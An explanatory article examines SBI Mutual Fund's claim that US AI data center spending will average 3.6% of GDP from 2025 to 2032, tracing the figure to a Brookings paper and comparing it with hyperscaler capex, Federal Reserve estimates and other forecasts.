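# SBI Mutual Fund's figure of 3.6% of US GDP for AI capital spending

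## What did SBI Mutual Fund say?

Since about 2023 the largest American technology companies have spent heavily on data centers, the buildings full of computer chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2026 SBI Mutual Fund, one of India's largest fund houses, said it expected AI capital spending to average about 3.6% of US gross domestic product (GDP) a year between 2025 and 2032, compared with 1.1% in the dotcom cycle around 2000 and 2.2% in the nineteenth-century railroad boom. It also warned that technology companies are borrowing on a huge scale, and that the spending may not last if AI revenues come into doubt. The Indian news agency IANS reported this on 9 November in *India likely to benefit from slowdown in AI investment cycle* (2026).

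Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years. If a company pays $10 billion for a data center's building, power equipment and chips, that is capital expenditure, while electricity and engineers' salaries are running costs. The company spends most of the $10 billion before the data center earns anything, and recovers it over many years, if at all. Someone has to supply the cash in the meantime, so discussions of capex forecasts quickly turn to debt.

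GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and a share of GDP is one year's spending divided by that total. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so 3.6% of it is more than $1 trillion a year. Expressing spending as a share of GDP allows comparisons between years as far apart as 1880 and 2026, despite changes in the value of the dollar and the size of the economy. The share measures only how large the spending is, not whether it is useful.

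### The argument

SBI Mutual Fund says the AI building boom has supported strong growth, above all in the United States. Earlier, in the fund house's *2026 Outlook* (January 2026), the economists Namrata Mittal and Varnika Khemani attributed half of US growth to AI capex and put growth without it at closer to 1%.

Spending of a few percent of GDP can supply half of growth because growth is only the change in GDP from one year to the next. Suppose output rises from $1,000 to $1,020 while data center spending rises from $20 to $30. The spending is still only about 3% of output, but it provides $10 of the extra $20. If spending stays at $30 the following year, it adds nothing to growth, so the US economy could lose this support even if no company cuts its budget. Simple calculations like this overstate AI's contribution somewhat, because many of the chips come from Taiwan and statisticians subtract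 imports when they calculate GDP.

SBI Funds also said, according to IANS's summary, that massive borrowing by hyperscalers and other technology firms is putting pressure on long-term bond yields. The hyperscalers are the five largest builders and users of data centers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and its yield is the annual return it pays at its current price. A bond that pays $5 a year and sells for $100 yields 5%. If buyers will pay only $90, it yields about 5.6%, and somewhat more counting the gain from receiving $100 at the end. The next company that wants to borrow must then offer a similar return. Heavy sales of new bonds raise yields because sellers have to accept lower prices to find enough buyers. Governments and home buyers then pay more to borrow too, as do the hyperscalers each time they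 borrow again.

SBI Mutual Fund's emphasis was different in January, when it named loose fiscal and monetary policy as a reason long-term yields had climbed relative to short-term ones in rich countries. It also expected the US budget deficit to stay above 6% for some years. Government deficits and AI borrowing can push yields up together, but the press account gives no estimate of how much of the pressure comes from technology companies, so the claim is hard to test.

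SBI Funds warned that if AI revenues come into doubt, "sustaining capex at current financing costs could come under ...". The higher the interest rate, the smaller the revenue shortfall a project can survive. For example, a hypothetical company borrows $10 billion for a data center that earns $650 million a year after running costs. At an interest rate of 5%, it owes $500 million a year in interest and has $150 million left towards repaying the loan and replacing the chips. At 7%, it owes $700 million and loses money from the start. If the data center's earnings fell to $450 million, the company would lose money at either rate.

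The wording is cautious. In the passages that IANS quotes, SBI Funds doesn't give a probability that revenues will disappoint, a date, or a level of revenue that would be too low. It also refers to doubts about revenue, which can arise well before any shortfall. Lenders set their terms based on what they expect a borrower to earn, so if they lowered their expectations, construction could slow while sales of AI services were still rising.

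From there, SBI Funds expects the effects to spread to related sectors, US shares, US growth and how investors divide their money among assets. The effect on related sectors is almost automatic, because chip makers and suppliers of power equipment depend on orders from data center builders. If AI capex supplied half of the growth, as the January estimate suggests, half of the growth is at risk when that spending stalls. Share prices could fall before related sectors or growth are affected, since they already reflect the sales and profits that investors expect from further building.

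The last step in the argument gave the story its headline. "The AI trade has sucked in capital from most other assets", SBI Funds wrote, meaning the buying of whatever stands to gain from AI, and a weaker AI trade should send capital elsewhere. Neither of the passages that IANS quotes mentions India. IANS makes that connection in its own opening sentence, which includes the word "potentially", but its headline drops the word and calls India "likely to benefit". October's markets offered some support for the idea. India's two main share indices, the Nifty and the Sensex, rose by about 1.9% and 2.7%, while shares in emerging markets as a whole fell 6.6% and those in South Korea, a center of memory-chip production, fell 16.2%. One month is weak evidence for a shift in global capital, and Kaul (2026), in *AI, Oil and Why Dalal Street Has Little Reason to Relax*, warned on the same day that investors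 who count on such a shift to Indian shares may be in for an expensive surprise.

### The fund house and its report

SBI Funds Management, often called SBI Funds in the press, runs SBI Mutual Fund. State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, controls the company, and the French asset manager Amundi has long held a minority stake. The fund had more than ₹12 trillion (roughly $135 billion) in assets at the end of September 2025, about three-quarters of it in shares, according to Sharma (2025), *Sideways trend could continue for several months, says SBI MF’s Singh*. Mutual funds are the core of the business. Brokerages also expect longer-term growth from managed portfolios and alternative funds, which mostly serve wealthier clients, according to Business Today's *Beyond mutual funds* (2026).

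The November report was most likely an issue of the fund house's regular market review. It reviewed the previous month's prices, commented briefly on the Indian economy and drew conclusions for investors. Other SBI Funds reports follow the same pattern. Free Press Journal, a Mumbai newspaper, covered one on November 2025 by Rajeev Radhakrishnan, the chief investment officer for bonds, and Gaurav Mehta, who heads a line of specialized share funds. Another, covered in Lokmat Times' *Equity investment environment remains cautious amid uncertainty, rising crude prices* (2026), reviewed April 2026 and described Indian bonds maturing in one to two years as attractive. Advice that specific is for people deciding where to invest their own or their clients' money. Some of them are abroad, as Amundi's *India Newsletter December 2025* (2025) presents the fund house's views on Indian shares to Amundi's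 readers.

Press coverage of the November report is based largely on the one agency story. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Investment Concerns Could Shift Capital Towards India* reprints that story with a notice that the newspaper's editors changed only the headline, so it is not a second account. EconoTimes noted on 12 November, in *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*, that the business channel NDTV Profit also covered the warning about revenues and financing costs.

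The timing helps to explain the interest in the report. The agency story mentions the fall in oil prices after the US midterm elections of 3 November, and the passage's place in the story suggests that it comes from the report. If so, SBI Funds finished writing in the same week that AI shares fell sharply. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a US index heavy in technology companies, lost 5.5%. *Dead Load* (Rastogi, 2026) records that the main index of US chip stocks lost 12.25%, its worst day since March 2020. By the following Monday, SBI Funds was not alone in warning about the AI trade.

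Yet the fall does not support the mechanism that SBI Funds described. Kaul attributes it to investors' fear of opposition to new data centers, after the Democrats campaigned on the spread of data centers and won both houses of Congress. Any explanation of a single day's trading is partly guesswork, but the fund house's argument depends on a different fear, that AI will not earn enough to pay for the data centers.

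### The source of the percentages

The three percentages in SBI Mutual Fund's market review match those in a paper that Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, had published six weeks earlier through Brookings, a research institute in Washington. EconoTimes gives his figures as 3.63% for AI from 2025 through 2032, 2.24% for the railroads and 1.10% for telecommunications and fiber. Rounded to one decimal place, these are the fund house's 3.6%, 2.2% and 1.1%, and its forecast covers the same eight years, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

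IANS names no source for the percentages, so its story doesn't show whether SBI Funds credited the paper. The agency paraphrases the figures rather than quoting them, and writes "is projected" without saying who made the projection. Van Nieuwerburgh's 1.10% is an annual average for 1996 through 2003, but IANS attaches the 1.1% to the "dotcom cycle in 2000", which a reader could take for the figure of a single year. The slip may be the fund house's or the agency's. Three days after the IANS story, EconoTimes reported the Brookings figures and the fund house's warning in one article but did not connect the two.

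The 3.6% in the American research institute's paper and the 3.6% in the Indian investment company's report very likely come from a single estimate, so the fund house's use of the figure adds no new evidence that it is right. Readers who see it in both places may assume that two groups of analysts arrived at it separately. SBI Funds added the investment argument, which goes from revenue to financing costs and then to where capital might go next.

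SBI Funds Management does have a financial interest in that argument. It earns fees on the money it manages, most of which is in Indian investments, so it gains if investors move money into them. Its home market had also had a poor year. In dollar terms, Indian shares trailed those of emerging markets as a whole by nearly 30% in 2025, the widest gap since 1993 according to Amundi. In January, before making the November argument, SBI Mutual Fund already expected foreign money to return and India to receive "its fair share of flows", because Indian shares had become less expensive relative to those of other emerging markets.

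In its January outlook, the fund house predicted only a "measured" rise in the largest Indian shares, and in May it called the environment for buying shares in India cautious, Lokmat Times reported. Its commercial interest is still a reason to scrutinize its claim that India would gain from an AI slowdown, but not to distrust the 3.6%, which Van Nieuwerburgh had already published in a study of American data centers.

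## Where does the 3.6% come from and how is it calculated?

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) prices one AI data center, estimates how much capacity the United States will build, and multiplies the two. With some adjustments, this gives him $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 through 2032. He then compares the yearly average with the GDP he expects over those years and gets 3.63%. He wrote this version for a Brookings conference on 24–25 September 2026. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates economists' papers before journals publish them, issued *Financing the AI Buildout* as a working paper in October.

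A March draft put the figure at 2.8%. The September draft uses the same price for a data center and has less capacity opening by 2032, so the increase comes from other parts of the calculation.

### The price of one campus

The basic unit is a campus for training AI models that draws 200 megawatts (MW) of power. Running nonstop, it would use as much electricity as 170,000 average American households. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that it costs $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Five such campuses would draw one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, so a gigawatt of capacity costs about $41 billion.

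The building costs $11 million per MW. The spending on power infrastructure covers substations, high-voltage lines and the connection to the grid, but not the power stations that will have to be built to run the campuses.

Van Nieuwerburgh has calculated the $5.6 billion for equipment in two ways. In March, he assumed that 70% of the campus's capacity would run graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations, and that this equipment cost $40 million per MW. Multiplying 200 MW by 70% and $40 million gives $5.6 billion. In September, he counted racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of the 200 MW, which leaves 166.7 MW for computers. Each Nvidia GB300 rack draws about 142 kilowatts, so the campus can run about 1,170 of them. At $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, and the rest of the equipment accounts for the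 other $0.9 billion.

The March draft had about 2,000 racks on a campus of the same size. The new count is two-fifths lower but the equipment cost is unchanged, so the new count looks more like a fuller description of the old estimate than a test of it.

GPU servers are the largest cost. In *Data Centers*, a set of slides from March, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) assigns 70% of equipment spending to GPU servers and their memory, 15% to the network that connects them, and the rest to storage, ordinary processors and assembly. GPU servers therefore cost about $3.9 billion, nearly half the campus's total cost. If they became 20% cheaper and nothing else changed, the 3.63% figure would fall to about 3.3%.

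The $41 billion is the cost per gigawatt of total power, including what the cooling system uses. The same campus costs about $49 billion per gigawatt used by the computing equipment alone. Some forecasts, such as McKinsey's *Powering AI*, count gigawatts of IT demand, so multiplying them by $41 billion gives a total that is too low.

Van Nieuwerburgh also assumes that the price of a gigawatt rises. In October, on the Brookings podcast *The $10 trillion question*, Aaron Klein asked him why the cost per campus did not fall when computing has become cheaper for decades. According to the Chinese translation that 许 published in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, Van Nieuwerburgh said that a gigawatt costs $41 billion in 2025 and that the cost goes up by 4% a year. At that rate, a gigawatt would cost about $54 billion by 2032.

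He gave two reasons why cheaper computing doesn't necessarily make data centers cheaper. First, his model measures a data center by the power it draws, not the calculations it performs, so a chip that does twice as much work per watt doesn't change the number of gigawatts. Second, when calculations become cheaper, people want more of them. Developers train larger models, and users ask more questions. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox.

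The rebound effect is a good reason to expect demand for gigawatts to stay high, but a weaker reason to expect each gigawatt to become more expensive, because newer racks draw more power as well as costing more. If a rack costs twice as much as its predecessor and draws twice the power, the cost per gigawatt does not change. For that cost to rise by 4% a year, rack prices have to grow faster than rack power. That could happen, especially while one company dominates the supply of AI chips, but competition or a glut of chips could also push the cost down.

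### How much capacity companies will build

Van Nieuwerburgh's model divides about 527 GW of planned data center capacity into three groups, whose sizes EconoTimes reported in November. In the model, companies complete 182.8 GW (35%) between 2025 and 2032 and another 117.2 GW (22%) after 2032, and they never complete the remaining 226.9 GW (43%).

EconoTimes gives the totals but not the rule that separates the groups. A model can assign each project to a group by how far along it is, for example whether it has a permit, a grid connection or a tenant. Or it can give every project a probability, so that a 1 GW campus with a 40% chance of opening by 2032 counts as 0.4 GW. The published totals are compatible with either method. The first two groups add up to exactly 300.0 GW, which is suspiciously round for a sum over hundreds of separate projects. This may be a coincidence, or Van Nieuwerburgh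 may have set the eventual total first and then worked out how much of it would open by 2032.

Whatever the rule is, it has to remove many projects. Goldman Sachs says developers often apply in several regions at once and then build only on the best site. McKinsey likewise describes many requests for grid connections as speculative or duplicates. Inexperience is another risk, since companies that had never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, according to BNEF, Bloomberg's energy research service.

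Delays matter as well as cancellations because the forecast stops in 2032. In the past, only about 72% of data centers due to open within the next four quarters did so on time. Goldman Sachs expects about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the coming year to arrive on time, and it considers projects with later dates even less reliable. These figures measure delays, so they can't confirm or refute Van Nieuwerburgh's assumption that 43% will not open. But if two-fifths of the capacity due within a year is late, expecting well over half of a much longer list to open eventually is rather optimistic.

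Van Nieuwerburgh himself described 183 GW as conservative (Schneider, 2026, *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*). He may be right, because a list of projects drawn up in 2026 leaves out those not yet announced, and some of these could still open by 2032. Construction typically takes 18 to 24 months once a developer has its permits. However, the wait for a grid connection, which averages four years according to Van Nieuwerburgh's slides, limits how many can open in time. Most campuses that join the queue after 2028 will open too late to count unless they generate their own power.

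The US had about 57 GW of data centers in September 2026, so the forecast implies roughly four times as much by the end of 2032. The forecast's 183 GW includes data centers opened since the start of 2025, so it overlaps slightly with the 57 GW. BNEF expects a lower total even three years later, about 195 GW in 2035. Data centers drawing 183 GW continuously would use about as much electricity as all American homes do now.

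Construction would have to speed up every year. If companies open 5 GW in 2025, 10 GW in 2026, and about 5 GW more each year than in the year before, they reach 183 GW in 2032. They would open about 40 GW in that year alone, the equivalent of 200 of Van Nieuwerburgh's campuses.

### From $7.5 trillion to $10.3 trillion

At the 2025 price of $41 billion per GW, the 182.8 GW due by 2032 would cost $7.5 trillion. The published total is $2.8 trillion higher. Part of the difference comes from rising costs, and the rest is what companies spend by the end of 2032 on data centers that open later.

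The size of each part depends on the pace of construction. If companies open the same amount of capacity every year, a 4% annual rise in cost raises the total from $7.5 trillion to about $8.6 trillion. If they start slowly and speed up, as in the example above, they buy more of the capacity later, at higher prices, and the total is about $9.0 trillion. Rising costs therefore add roughly between $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion.

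That leaves $1.3 trillion to $1.7 trillion for the later projects. The 117 GW that opens after 2032 would cost about $6.3 trillion at 2032 prices, so companies would have paid for roughly a fifth to a quarter of it by the end of 2032. This is plausible because a campus that opens in mid-2033 will be well into construction in 2032, and its owner will have bought the land and much of the electrical equipment, while the owner of a campus that opens in 2036 will have spent very little.

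The $10.3 trillion is therefore not the price of 183 GW. Dividing it by 183 gives $56 billion per GW, which is more than a gigawatt costs in any year of the forecast.

### What the total includes

The total covers US data centers, their power infrastructure and their computing equipment. It excludes running costs and research. It also excludes campuses that American companies build abroad, so it does not match the hyperscalers' combined worldwide budgets.

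The $10.3 trillion total almost certainly also excludes replacement chips. Van Nieuwerburgh defines it as investment in the 183 GW and in projects that companies complete later, all of which is new capacity. The arithmetic supports this reading, since new construction accounts for the whole total without unusual assumptions.

Leaving out replacements matters because AI equipment does not last long. In his slides, Van Nieuwerburgh gives it an economic life of about five years, so chips installed in 2025 will be due for replacement in 2030. If construction speeds up as in the earlier example, companies will open about 30 GW by the end of 2027 and will need to re-equip all of it by the end of 2032. At $28 billion of equipment per GW in 2025, rising by 4% a year, that would cost about $1.1 trillion and raise the average from 3.6% of GDP to about 4.0%. The higher figure is more relevant to SBI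 Mutual Fund's concern, which was how much money the AI industry has to find. However, owners could keep old chips running longer, and probably would if money were short.

Multiplying all 183 GW by $41 billion could also overstate the cost, because it treats every new data center as a campus for training AI models. Some of the new buildings will do ordinary work, such as storing files or running company websites, with less expensive equipment. BNEF expects AI to take up more than half of US data center capacity, which leaves room for a good deal of other work. For example, if a fifth of the 183 GW held equipment at half the price, the total cost would be about 7% lower.

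### Dividing by GDP

Spread over eight years, $10.3 trillion is about $1.29 trillion a year. That is 3.63% of GDP if GDP averages about $35.5 trillion over the period. GDP was about $30.8 trillion in 2025 and would average $35.5 trillion if it grew by 4% a year from there, so Van Nieuwerburgh's central case appears to assume growth of about 4%. This is nominal growth, which includes inflation. It is the right measure here because the spending is also in each year's dollars.

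Another figure from the paper supports this reading. Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, reports that the data centers would need $3.7 trillion of yearly revenue by 2032, or roughly 9% of GDP, to earn a 10% return. That implies a 2032 GDP of about $41 trillion, which is close to the $40.5 trillion that 4% annual growth from 2025 would produce.

Imports do not count towards GDP, so the spending adds much less to the economy than its share suggests. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy and estimated that data center construction alone had raised GDP by about 0.3% so far.

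Faster growth would make the same spending a smaller share of GDP. In the podcast, Van Nieuwerburgh said that with nominal growth of 5% (3% inflation plus 2% real growth), spending would average about 3.5% of GDP. With real growth of 4%, which he attributed to a strong AI-driven rise in productivity, it would still average about 3%. He concluded that a change of one percentage point in growth makes little difference.

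The table repeats the calculation, starting from GDP of $30.8 trillion in 2025 and keeping total spending at $10.3 trillion. The 4% real growth case keeps inflation at 3%, so nominal growth is 7%. In one column, companies spend the same amount every year. In the other, spending is $0.4 trillion in 2025 and $0.8 trillion in 2026, close to the hyperscalers' own totals for those years, and rises to $1.85 trillion in 2032. The figures in that column are averages of the eight yearly shares of GDP.

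| Nominal GDP growth | Van Nieuwerburgh | Equal spending each year | Rising spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.63% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 5% | about 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 7% | about 3% | 3.3% | 3.2% |

The 5% case matches, but the last case is slightly off because both columns stay above 3%. Van Nieuwerburgh may have been rounding in conversation, or his model may put more of the spending close to 2032, when fast growth would have made GDP much larger. If spending were equal each year, nominal growth would have to exceed 9% a year to bring the average down to 3.0%. His general point holds, and the recalculated figures support it more strongly than his own do.

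The timing of the spending affects individual years more than the average. With rising spending and 4% growth, companies spend 1.3% of GDP in 2025 and about 4.6% in 2032, so spending starts below the 3.6% average and ends above it.

The result depends more on the assumptions about data centers than on those about GDP. If a gigawatt still cost $41 billion in 2032, the average would be about 3%, so removing the 4% rise in cost lowers the figure by more than a productivity boom would. Every 10 GW that companies cancel out of the 183 GW lowers the average by about 0.17 percentage points, so it would be about 2.7% if they finished only 130 GW. Van Nieuwerburgh's two examples vary only GDP growth, which is the safest part of the calculation.

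### Why the March figure was lower

The March calculation was simpler. Van Nieuwerburgh took 200 GW of planned capacity from a map by the National Laboratory of the Rockies. This US government laboratory combines commercial lists of data centers with data on power lines and fiber networks. He multiplied the capacity by $41 billion per gigawatt and got $8.2 trillion. Spread over eight years, with nominal GDP growing 5% a year, this came to 2.8% of GDP. He assumed that costs would not rise and that companies would build everything they had planned, and he counted nothing after 2032.

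The next table shows the steps from one draft to the other, changing one assumption at a time. The intermediate rows are recalculations that appear in neither draft. The range in the fourth row comes from the two paces of construction described earlier.

| Assumption changed | Total, 2025–32 | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | $8.2 trillion | 2.8% |
| GDP grows by 4% a year instead of 5% | $8.2 trillion | 2.9% |
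| 183 GW open by 2032 instead of 200 GW | $7.5 trillion | 2.6% |
| Cost per GW rises by 4% a year | $8.6–9.0 trillion | 3.0–3.2% |
| Early spending on later projects counts | $10.3 trillion | 3.6% |

Nearly all of the increase comes from the last two rows, which add about half a percentage point each. Both changes improve the method, because prices change over eight years and companies pay for data centers before they open. Neither is evidence that the boom grew between March and September. The list of projects did grow, however. The September model starts from about 527 GW, compared with 200 GW of planned capacity and another 36 GW under construction in March.

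The March figure was also low by Van Nieuwerburgh's own numbers. His slides list the 36 GW under construction separately from the 200 GW, and his total covers only the 200 GW. Including the 36 GW would have added as much as $1.5 trillion, minus whatever the builders had already spent, and could have raised the average to about 3.3%. He also described the 200 GW as growth over 2026–2032, which is seven years, but divided the cost by eight. Dividing the original total by seven would have given about 3.1%.

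## Is AI spending on course to average 3.6% of GDP?

AI spending has not reached 3.6% of US GDP in any year. In 2026 it will be about 2.5% by the broadest measure and about half that by the narrowest. Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast assumes that construction speeds up, so a slow start doesn't refute it. But to reach $10.3 trillion, spending has to average more than 4% of GDP from 2027 to 2032.

### What the hyperscalers have spent

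The five hyperscalers' capex rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh expected more than $800 billion in 2026. Third-quarter results support that estimate. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their full-year guidance totals $720–740 billion, so Oracle, the fifth hyperscaler, would need to spend $60–80 billion for the group to reach $800 billion.

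The companies have not yet given figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gave a similar estimate in June of $1.09 trillion for all five, as reported in Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its capex for 2026. Some of that is for energy and inventory, but commitments on this scale make a sudden stop in spending in 2027 unlikely.

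The table below assumes that GDP grows by 4% a year after 2025 and treats the hyperscalers' capex as if it were all the spending in Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast. The last row shows the later spending needed to bring the total to $10.3 trillion.

| Year | Capex of the five hyperscalers | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | 0.5% |
| 2025 | $400 billion | 1.3% |
| 2026 | $800 billion | 2.5% |
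| 2027 (forecast) | $1.09 trillion | 3.3% |
| 2028–32 (yearly average needed) | $1.6 trillion | 4.3% |

For AI spending to average 3.6% of GDP, capex would have to grow by about 13% a year after 2027 and reach $2 trillion, or 5% of GDP, in 2032. That growth rate is much slower than the doubling in 2026, though 13% of $1 trillion is more than the hyperscalers' entire capex in 2020. If spending stayed at its 2027 level of $1.09 trillion, the eight-year average would be 2.7% of GDP. So the forecast holds only if spending keeps growing for several years beyond any guidance the companies have given.

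Van Nieuwerburgh has since lowered his estimate. His updated central case is nearly $9 trillion of investment and 188 GW of new capacity by 2032, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (22 October 2026). The total fell even though capacity rose slightly, probably because the update leaves out early spending on data centers that open after 2032. Under his earlier cost assumptions and a steady pace of construction, 188 GW would cost $8.9 trillion, excluding spending on later projects.

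On the same GDP assumptions, $9 trillion is about 3.2% of GDP. The $9 trillion estimate was public more than two weeks before the press reported SBI Mutual Fund's 3.6%. It is also easier to reach than 3.6%, because spending would have to average about 3.5% of GDP from 2027 to 2032, only slightly above the level forecast for 2027.

### How much of it is AI spending in the United States?

The hyperscalers publish their capex every quarter, but it doesn't match what Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts because some of the money is spent abroad. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, uses 70% as the US share of spending on data center networks and considers that consistent with where the hyperscalers invest. At that share, about $560 billion of the $800 billion would be spent in the United States in 2026, or 1.7% of GDP.

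Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's capex was $79 billion in the third quarter, of which $51 billion went to its cloud division and the rest to its other businesses, including warehouses and deliveries.

Other gaps make the capex figure too low. Hyperscalers increasingly lease data centers, so their capex could understate total investment by a growing amount, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a research note for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Meta, for example, is paying only 20% of the $41 billion cost of two campuses in Louisiana and Texas and will rent them once they open. Companies outside the five also build data centers. SpaceX owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists as the largest AI data center in the world.

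Official statistics avoid most of these problems because they record what companies install in the United States, whoever pays for it, but they have no category for AI. The Census Bureau publishes spending on data center construction, which leaves out the computers inside. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes investment in computers, which includes ordinary office machines. Soto and colleagues recommend following both series together with company capex.

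Federal Reserve economists Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) estimated national data center investment in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*. They extended the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment, attributed everything above it to data centers, and added construction. Their method leaves out servers that companies assemble themselves, so the total may be too low. It also leaves out equipment that data centers would have bought on the old trend, some of which belongs in Van Nieuwerburgh's total.

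They then built a second estimate from individual projects, using records from Dodge Construction Network, a company that tracks building plans. In past data, developers abandoned a third of planned data centers and began building the rest after about 11 months on average. A $1 billion project typically takes 19 months to build, and the economists spread its cost evenly over that time, at about $53 million a month. They applied these rules to every project on Dodge's list in September 2025 and ran the calculation 1,000 times, with a different set of projects abandoned each time. For past quarters, the results were close to the national total.

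In their average result, investment rose from a yearly rate of $60 billion at the end of 2024 to $180 billion a year later and $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026. Results for that quarter ranged from $240 billion to $450 billion, depending mainly on whether a few enormous projects such as Stargate went ahead. Beyond about a year, the result depends on plans that developers have yet to announce. By the end of 2027, investment would be running at about $360 billion a year if developers announced new plans at a quarter of the 2024–25 pace, $610 billion if they kept to that pace and more than $900 billion if they doubled it.

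Actual spending has been close to the highest of these scenarios. Furman uses the same trend method but adds communications equipment, which makes his figures somewhat higher. He finds that investment was above trend by 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, or about $420 billion a year, and expects the gap to reach 1.6%, or about $520 billion, by the end of the year. In the scenario where new plans doubled, the figure is $526 billion.

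Even in that scenario, spending reaches only about 2.7% of GDP at the end of 2027. On this measure, it would then have to average nearly 5% of GDP from 2028 to 2032 to reach $10.3 trillion.

An earlier estimate, in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), used nearly the same method and put AI-related investment at 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That investment had raised computing infrastructure of every kind to about 1.5% of GDP, from an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022. The doubling in the title therefore refers to all computing infrastructure, and AI accounts for roughly all of the increase, or about half of the total.

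| Measure | Period | Yearly rate | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capex, worldwide and for all purposes | 2026 | over $800 billion | 2.5% |
| All US investment in data centers, computers and communications equipment | Q3 2026 | $840 billion | 2.5% |
| The part of that investment above its old trend | Q3 2026 | $420 billion | 1.3% |
| Federal Reserve economists' estimate from project data | Q2 2026 | $370 billion | 1.2% |
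| AI-related data centers, hardware and networks | Q1 2026 | $250 billion | 0.8% |

The second row, also Furman's, matches the hyperscalers' total almost exactly. This is largely a coincidence, since nearly half of Furman's figure is investment that would have happened on the old trend without an AI boom. The figure most comparable with Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast is probably between 1.3% and 2.5%. The research firm TS Lombard estimates about 2% for 2026, according to *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026).

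To reach the 3.6% average, spending from 2027 to 2032 would have to average 4.1% of GDP using the hyperscalers' figures, or 4.4% using above-trend investment. These averages are close because 2025 and 2026 make up so little of the total. The growth required is very different, however. Spending would have to grow by 19% a year from 2027 to 2032 if it starts from the hyperscalers' $800 billion, but by about 44% a year if it starts from above-trend investment, which will average roughly $380 billion in 2026.

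### Other forecasts

Goldman Sachs forecasts $7.6 trillion of AI investment for 2026–31. In 2025, McKinsey estimated that AI data centers would need $5.2 trillion worldwide by 2030. Also in 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast $2.9 trillion for 2025–28, a figure Van Nieuwerburgh cites in his March draft. These totals cover different periods, so the table compares each one's annual average with average US GDP over the same years.

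| Forecast | Years | Total | Yearly average | Equivalent share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | 2025–32 | $10.3 trillion | $1.29 trillion | 3.6% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October 2026 | 2025–32 | nearly $9 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 3.2% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026–31 | $7.6 trillion | $1.27 trillion | 3.6% |
| McKinsey (AI only) | 2025–30 | $5.2 trillion | $0.87 trillion | 2.5% |
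| Morgan Stanley | 2025–28 | $2.9 trillion | $0.73 trillion | 2.2% |

Goldman Sachs's total of $7.6 trillion is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's September forecast only if all the spending takes place in the United States. The total is probably worldwide, as McKinsey's is. If 70–80% of it goes to American data centers, that share comes to 2.5–2.9% of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh's September forecast implies about $8 trillion in the United States alone over the same six years, so the American part of Goldman Sachs's total would be a quarter to a third lower.

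Estimates of AI spending can differ more because of what they count than because of any disagreement about AI. Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) puts data center capital spending in 2025 at $770 billion, nearly twice what the five hyperscalers spent, because it counts every type of data center in every country.

The two forecasts from 2025 now look too low. If the hyperscalers spend what Wachter and Wachter expect, they will have spent about $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027. That would leave $0.6 trillion of Morgan Stanley's total for 2028, about half of what they would spend in 2027. McKinsey's total would also require spending to fall slightly after 2027. Forecasters have so far underestimated the boom, which is a reason not to dismiss Van Nieuwerburgh's figure as too high. But these underestimates all come from years when spending was accelerating, so they are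 weak evidence about 2030 or 2032.

### Power, chips and local opposition

Electricity is the most obvious physical limit. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh called it the binding constraint in many places, ahead of land and network connections. Rystad Energy reviewed announced projects worldwide one by one and concluded that over half of their planned power capacity is unlikely to exist by 2035. It blames queues for grid connections, slow equipment deliveries and permitting. Rystad's forecast is compatible with Van Nieuwerburgh's assumption that 35% of planned American capacity opens by 2032. His assumption that 57% eventually opens looks harder to reconcile with it, unless American projects do better than the rest or many of them open after 2035.

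A developer can avoid the queue by generating power on site, usually with gas. But gas turbine manufacturers have full order books for the next three years, so a turbine ordered today may not arrive before 2030. Utilities that want to build gas plants for the grid are waiting for the same turbines. As *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) points out, they also don't know how many data centers will be built to buy the power. That makes new plants hard to justify, even though data centers can't open without them. Plant developers seem willing to take the risk so far. During 2025, they canceled only 1.5 GW of the 51.6 GW of fossil-fuel plants that were in planning at the start of the year.

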